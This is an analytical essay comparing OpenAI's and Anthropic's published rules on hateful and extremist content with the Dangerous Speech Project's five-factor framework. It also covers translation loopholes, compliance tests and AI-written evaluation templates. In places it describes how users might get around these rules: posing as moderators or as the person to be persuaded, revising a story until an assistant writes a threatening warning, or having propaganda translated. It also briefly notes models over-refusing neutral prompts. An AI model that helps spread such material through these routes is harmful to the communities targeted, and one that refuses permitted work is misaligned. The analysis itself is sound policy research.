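OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Its rules on hate and extremism have probably changed little since the version of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in December 2025 added principles for teenage users. Another, on 18 August 2026, dealt mainly with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises, and how models describe their own abilities. Neither announcement mentions hate or extremism, though both updates included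 small unspecified edits.

### What OpenAI's models must not write

OpenAI forbids its models from generating hateful content about protected groups, which it defines by characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. Hateful content includes slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanizes. OpenAI also forbids content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence. Both are "root" rules, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can switch them off.

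The hate rule protects people but allows criticism of practices. If a user asks for reasons to put Christians in camps, the assistant should refuse and offer to discuss religion's role in public life instead. If the user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, the assistant should write it. By the same logic, it should write a paragraph criticizing a church's teaching or a gender clinic's treatments.

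Models may depict hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, provided they don't endorse it. They may also discuss violent extremism critically or factually, for example in news reporting and history. This is close to the distinction between using a hallmark of dangerous speech and quoting one.

OpenAI illustrates the exception with a user who asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. In the approved reply, the assistant quotes a three-word antisemitic slogan, attributes it to a leaflet from the 1930s and explains that it presents people as vermin. In the rejected reply, the assistant quotes the same slogan and dates it to the 1930s, but adds only that it was common at the time.

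An agitator could copy the slogan just as easily from either reply, so the approved reply gives later readers no extra protection. That reply mainly helps the user, who asked for an explanation. Both replies add very little risk, because the slogan is short and comes from existing propaganda.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join the Islamic State group (ISIS). The assistant should refuse, then offer an outline of how such pamphlets work: they create an "us vs. them" story, promise belonging and push for quick action. It can also describe the warning signs of recruitment and ways for families and teachers to respond. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant criticizes ISIS, denies endorsing its views and writes the pamphlet anyway, and rightly comments that the disclaimer makes no difference.

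A novelist would have trouble telling from OpenAI's rule on hateful content how far her racist villain may go. OpenAI lets its models depict gore in artistic contexts, but its exception for hateful content doesn't mention art. The exception also requires an "objective point of view", which the villain's racist speech can't have. Read literally, the rule would prevent the villain from saying anything racist, though OpenAI probably doesn't intend that.

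### When the reader matters

The rules on hateful and extremist content mostly concern the text itself, but OpenAI also considers who will read it. When a user seems vulnerable to radicalization, the assistant should de-escalate, discourage them from getting involved and, where relevant, explain that the ideology is harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing. In OpenAI's example, the user is thinking of joining ISIS because its members "say they defend traditions". A neutral account of how people usually join, from radicalization to travel, would be a mistake here, though it would presumably be acceptable for a student. The answer changes because of what the user has revealed about themselves, which would also matter in a dangerous-speech analysis of the audience.

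The reply OpenAI recommends is less convincing. It mentions ISIS's violence, warns of legal consequences and suggests talking to someone trustworthy or a crisis service, but never discusses traditions. A better reply might begin by asking which traditions the user means, since GPT-4 Turbo weakened conspiracy beliefs by addressing people's own reasons.

OpenAI also forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The assistant can write a speech for a candidate if the speech is addressed to a broad audience, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and generating political messages at scale.

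OpenAI's limit on tailored persuasion applies even if the target asks to be persuaded. Suppose a 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant can offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could otherwise evade the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The assistant therefore gives a reply that would be acceptable even if the user were lying.

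This rule would cover some versions of the barracks leaflet, such as one that plays on elderly residents' fears to persuade them to vote out the council. But dangerous speech doesn't have to concern an election or single out certain readers. A warning to the whole town that the families are storing petrol isn't targeted in OpenAI's sense, and it could be more dangerous than the leaflet about the council.

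### Transforming text the user supplies

Suppose the man has written the leaflet himself and wants the assistant to translate it into Polish for neighbours who read little English. Under OpenAI's exception for transformation requests, its models should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode, format or correct text the user has supplied, even if they would normally have to refuse to produce it.

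The exception covers "restricted or sensitive content". It seems to include hateful and extremist text, because the hate and extremism rules appear under the heading for sensitive content. OpenAI's examples, translating a question about buying cannabis into German and turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet, are much milder.

While transforming a text, the assistant must not add disallowed material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for causing harm. The user has to supply the text itself, not a title or link for the assistant to retrieve it with. A good purpose doesn't widen the exception. A moderator could have the assistant classify a thousand hateful posts, but it shouldn't write fifty new ones to test her filter, even if the operator confirms her job. This restricts honest moderators, but it also means that people gain nothing by pretending to be moderators.

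OpenAI argues that transforming a text adds minimal risk because the user already has it, and that simpler tools can already do much of this. It also notes that content moderators and data labelers have legitimate reasons to transform such material.

The argument about access works for a summary that only the user will read. But the danger also depends on what other people read. The Islamic State supporter who used AI to translate propaganda could already read the original, but many of his potential readers could not.

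The argument about simpler tools is stronger, since anybody can use free translation software. If that software would have produced an equally persuasive leaflet, the assistant adds almost no risk. But a capable assistant may translate more naturally, and readers may take a message more seriously when it sounds as if a neighbour wrote it.

Other transformations can make a text more dangerous without adding any claims. Summarizing a forty-page manifesto might make it short enough to forward on WhatsApp. Correcting the grammar of a rant could make its author look more trustworthy. Classifying a post as hateful, by contrast, doesn't produce a new version of it for others to read.

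The direction of a translation is a clue to the user's purpose. Someone translating a foreign text into their own language is probably trying to understand it, while someone translating their own text into a foreign language is probably trying to reach other people. There are innocent exceptions, such as a refugee who translates threats for the police.

When the direction of a translation is worrying, the assistant could use reported speech: "The writer claims that the families are storing petrol and tells readers to act before Friday." The police would learn what the threat was, though a court might need the exact wording. An agitator would have to rewrite the report as a leaflet.

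OpenAI acknowledges that the model often lacks enough context to detect misuse. It says it may take other precautions, such as blocking particular requests or monitoring unusual activity. But such monitoring would be unlikely to flag a single leaflet in Polish.

### Rules or judgment

Anthropic relies less on rules. In its constitution for Claude, it accepts that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for users to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic worries about their side effects in training. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the user, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule to refuse any text containing the word "parasites" could have a similar effect.

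Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in Claude. When ethics and helpfulness conflict, Claude should usually put ethics first, but weigh the two together rather than use helpfulness only to break ties.

Dangerous-speech analysis also depends on judgment, because the Dangerous Speech Project assigns no weights to its five factors. A model that follows Anthropic's approach can, in principle, consider all five, but users can't easily predict the result. A historian can look up OpenAI's "parasites" example before making a request, but she can't check in advance how Claude will weigh the details of her case.

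Anthropic favours firm rules when mistakes have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. A ready-to-forward warning that a group is about to attack seems to meet all three conditions. A mistake could get people killed, the assistant may know little about the place, and a user can keep changing his story until the assistant writes the warning.

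A narrow rule against writing such warnings as requested would therefore fit Anthropic's reasoning. The assistant could offer a factual notice instead. The rule shouldn't extend to historical quotations or harsh political arguments, where mistakes usually do less harm and the assistant can judge more from the text itself.

The published rules use the five factors very unevenly:

| Rule or guidance | Message | Speaker | Audience | Social and historical context | Medium |
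|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on hateful content | Slurs, insults, dehumanization | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| OpenAI on violent extremism | Praise or help for a violent agenda | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| OpenAI on radicalization | What the assistant tells the user | Not used | The user's vulnerability | Not used | Not used |
| OpenAI on targeted persuasion | Manipulative political appeals | Not used | The person or group targeted | Not used | Scale, under the separate usage policies |
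| OpenAI on transformation | Whether the user supplied the text | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Anthropic's list of considerations | Likelihood and severity of harm | Whether someone deceived Claude | Vulnerability of the people involved | Only as part of likelihood | How many people the harm would affect |

When OpenAI makes exceptions for "context", it means the setting of the text, such as a history lesson, while the Dangerous Speech Project uses the word for conditions in the place where people will read it. A history lesson about the Ahmadi would qualify for OpenAI's exception in both Toronto and Pakistan, although the risk of violence is very different in the two places.

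A search found no developer that cites the Dangerous Speech Project in its published rules for assistants. Companies may still use the project's framework privately. OpenAI, for example, says the public version of its Model Spec may not include every detail.

### Where the two tests disagree

A ban on hateful content about protected groups and a dangerous-speech test often give different answers about the same request:

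| Request | OpenAI's rule on hateful content | Dangerous-speech test |
|---|---|---|
| Taunts for a gay pupil | Refuse | Normally outside the definition, because the target is one person |
| A roommate advert that says "no white people" | Write it without the exclusion | Outside the definition, because discrimination isn't violence |
| A roommate advert that says "no parents" | Write it as asked | Outside the definition for the same reason |
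| A post calling journalists vermin | Probably not covered, because journalism is an occupation | Could be dangerous, because an occupation can define a group |
| A polite letter warning that the families across the river are collecting weapons | Probably not covered, because it contains no insult | Could be very dangerous in a tense town |
| A warning that "outsiders" are abducting children | Probably not covered, because outsiders aren't a protected group | Could be very dangerous where mobs have killed strangers |

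OpenAI uses the first three requests as examples. The assistant should refuse to write the taunts because they would hurt the pupil, even if nobody would attack him. The dangerous-speech test therefore can't replace a rule against hateful content.

The post about journalists shows a different weakness, which is that journalists are not clearly a protected group. OpenAI also discourages gratuitous abuse, but that rule concerns individuals, and users can override it. A model could stretch the definition of a protected group to include journalists, since OpenAI's list of characteristics ends with "etc." Still, a model that refused to call migrants vermin but agreed to call journalists vermin would fail the consistency test of changing the target.

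Broader principles might cover the polite letter and the kidnapping rumour. OpenAI says its models should never facilitate acts of violence and should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. But its examples of imminent harm include a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and a stranger outside the user's home, where the danger is obvious and mostly threatens the user. Any danger in the polite letter is apparent only if the assistant considers how the town might react.

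An assistant can check its own draft for a slur without knowing the town or believing anything the user says about his readers, which is a good reason to keep group-based rules.

Another rule could cover both the rumour and the letter by barring the assistant from presenting an unverified claim of a threat from any group as fact, however polite the wording. The assistant could apply this rule to the draft without knowing the town, but it would still need to know the town to judge a true report, which can also be dangerous.

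### How closely do models follow the rules?

OpenAI says the models it has released don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In its own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. OpenAI has since released more models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

The scores cover everything from safety to personality and tone, so an overall score of 87%, for example, doesn't show how often a model breaks the rule on hateful content. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test.

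*SpecEval* (2025) also tests how well models follow their developers' published rules. It varies both the model being tested and the model that judges the answers, which is sensible because judges make mistakes, such as overlooking refusals in Farsi.

Even perfect compliance with published rules wouldn't show that a model handles dangerous speech well. A model could follow OpenAI's rule on hateful content and still write the letter about the families across the river.

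Other tests assess behaviour more directly, but most measure only one kind of failure. When Dukić and colleagues posed as extremists, neither ChatGPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave any of the most dangerous kinds of reply, but a chatbot that refused everything would probably have done as well. In the cross-lingual test where GPT-5.2 refused neutral English prompts, a chatbot that refused nothing would have had a perfect score. The two results involve different models and prompts, so they don't show how one model balances the two failures.

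A better test of dangerous-speech judgment would keep the request the same and change one factor at a time. Dorn and colleagues did something similar when they changed only what they told models about the person who wrote a slur.

An assistant could be tested on three versions of the request for the message about abducted children. In the first, the user mentions that the town is quiet. In the second, she says that a mob killed a stranger there last week. In the third, she is a local official trying to stop the rumour. An assistant would fail if it refused all three or wrote the same alarming message each time. People who know the area would have to judge the answers.

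### Turning dangerous speech into text patterns

Evaluating thousands of replies requires criteria that software can apply. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, a May 2026 paper, researchers from Cornell University and Microsoft tried using AI to write such criteria. Their subject was "hate-based rhetoric", which is broader than dangerous speech, but they used Benesch's framework for part of it.

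The researchers represented the concept as sentence templates with gaps and listed the values that could fill each gap. They produced three versions. OpenAI's o3 wrote the first from a single prompt. For the second, o3 reviewed the literature, simulated a discussion among eleven experts, then drafted and criticized the templates over several rounds. The simulated experts included a human rights lawyer, an extremism analyst and a content moderator. The researchers wrote the third version by hand, based on an earlier scheme for labelling posts from Gab.

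In the single-prompt version, the template based on dangerous speech covers text that calls for, encourages or praises harmful action against a protected class. The harm can be violence, exclusion or deportation, loss of civil rights, or economic damage. The template also has a blank for whether the writer, the reader or somebody else is supposed to carry out the action.

The version with simulated experts covers text "demanding or predicting" harm, including commands, threats, policy proposals and forecasts that somebody will attack the group. Another template, which comes closest to accusation in a mirror, covers text that portrays one group as the victim of another and urges a countermeasure in defence.

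These templates preserve much of the message but little of the other four factors. They record who is supposed to cause the harm, and they can identify the reader as the person urged to act. They don't record whether anyone listens to the speaker, whether the reader is frightened, whether the groups have fought before, or how many people will receive the text. A threat in a president's broadcast would get the same labels as an identical threat in the diary of someone with no influence.

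The handwritten version keeps one question about the audience, which is whether they understood the language as a call to violence. This question appears in the instructions for identifying such calls, which cite Benesch's 2012 work, and only the interpretation of the people most likely to react counts. Neither AI-written version includes the question, perhaps because it is so hard to answer from a text. The handwritten version doesn't supply the evidence about readers needed to answer it.

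The message about outsiders abducting children could get somebody killed, but it would probably match none of the templates. It names no protected group and insults nobody, and "Watch for them" isn't clearly one of the listed countermeasures, which are restrictive laws, ostracism, vigilantism and violent retaliation.

An expert who co-wrote the paper spent about 15 hours assessing the three versions and gave each 1 out of 5 for clarity. The AI-written versions scored 2 for how easily someone could turn them into a measurement and 3 for detail, while the handwritten one scored 1 on both. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the handwritten version is worse, because the original scheme wasn't designed to meet those criteria.

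They also tested how much the versions had in common. GPT-5.4 used each version to label the same 2,000 Gab posts, and a statistical model then tried to predict one set of labels from another. The score was:

> Recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty remaining after seeing the first set of labels ÷ uncertainty beforehand)

A score of 1 means the first set of labels fully predicts the second, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. The six comparisons scored between 0.345 and 0.505, so knowing one set of labels removed about a third to a half of the uncertainty about another. A company's report that its model rarely produced hate-based rhetoric could therefore depend heavily on which version the company had used.

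The Gab posts came from social media, not from assistants' replies, and the researchers didn't test whether their templates led to better labels. Still, written templates let critics see exactly what the evaluator counts, which an unexplained score does not. Someone who thinks a demand for deportations is ordinary politics can object to that value and recalculate the result without it.

One template requires comparing the reply with the request, because it covers stereotypes or slurs that a model adds without being asked. The researchers acknowledge that concepts defined jointly by what users and systems do may need a different structure. Dangerous speech in a private chat is one such concept.

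Templates for private chats could also record the format the user requested, the readers and place he mentioned, and any recent violence he described. Each blank would need "unknown" as an option, which evaluators would probably use often. They could then distinguish a leaflet whose readers aren't susceptible from one whose readers are unknown.
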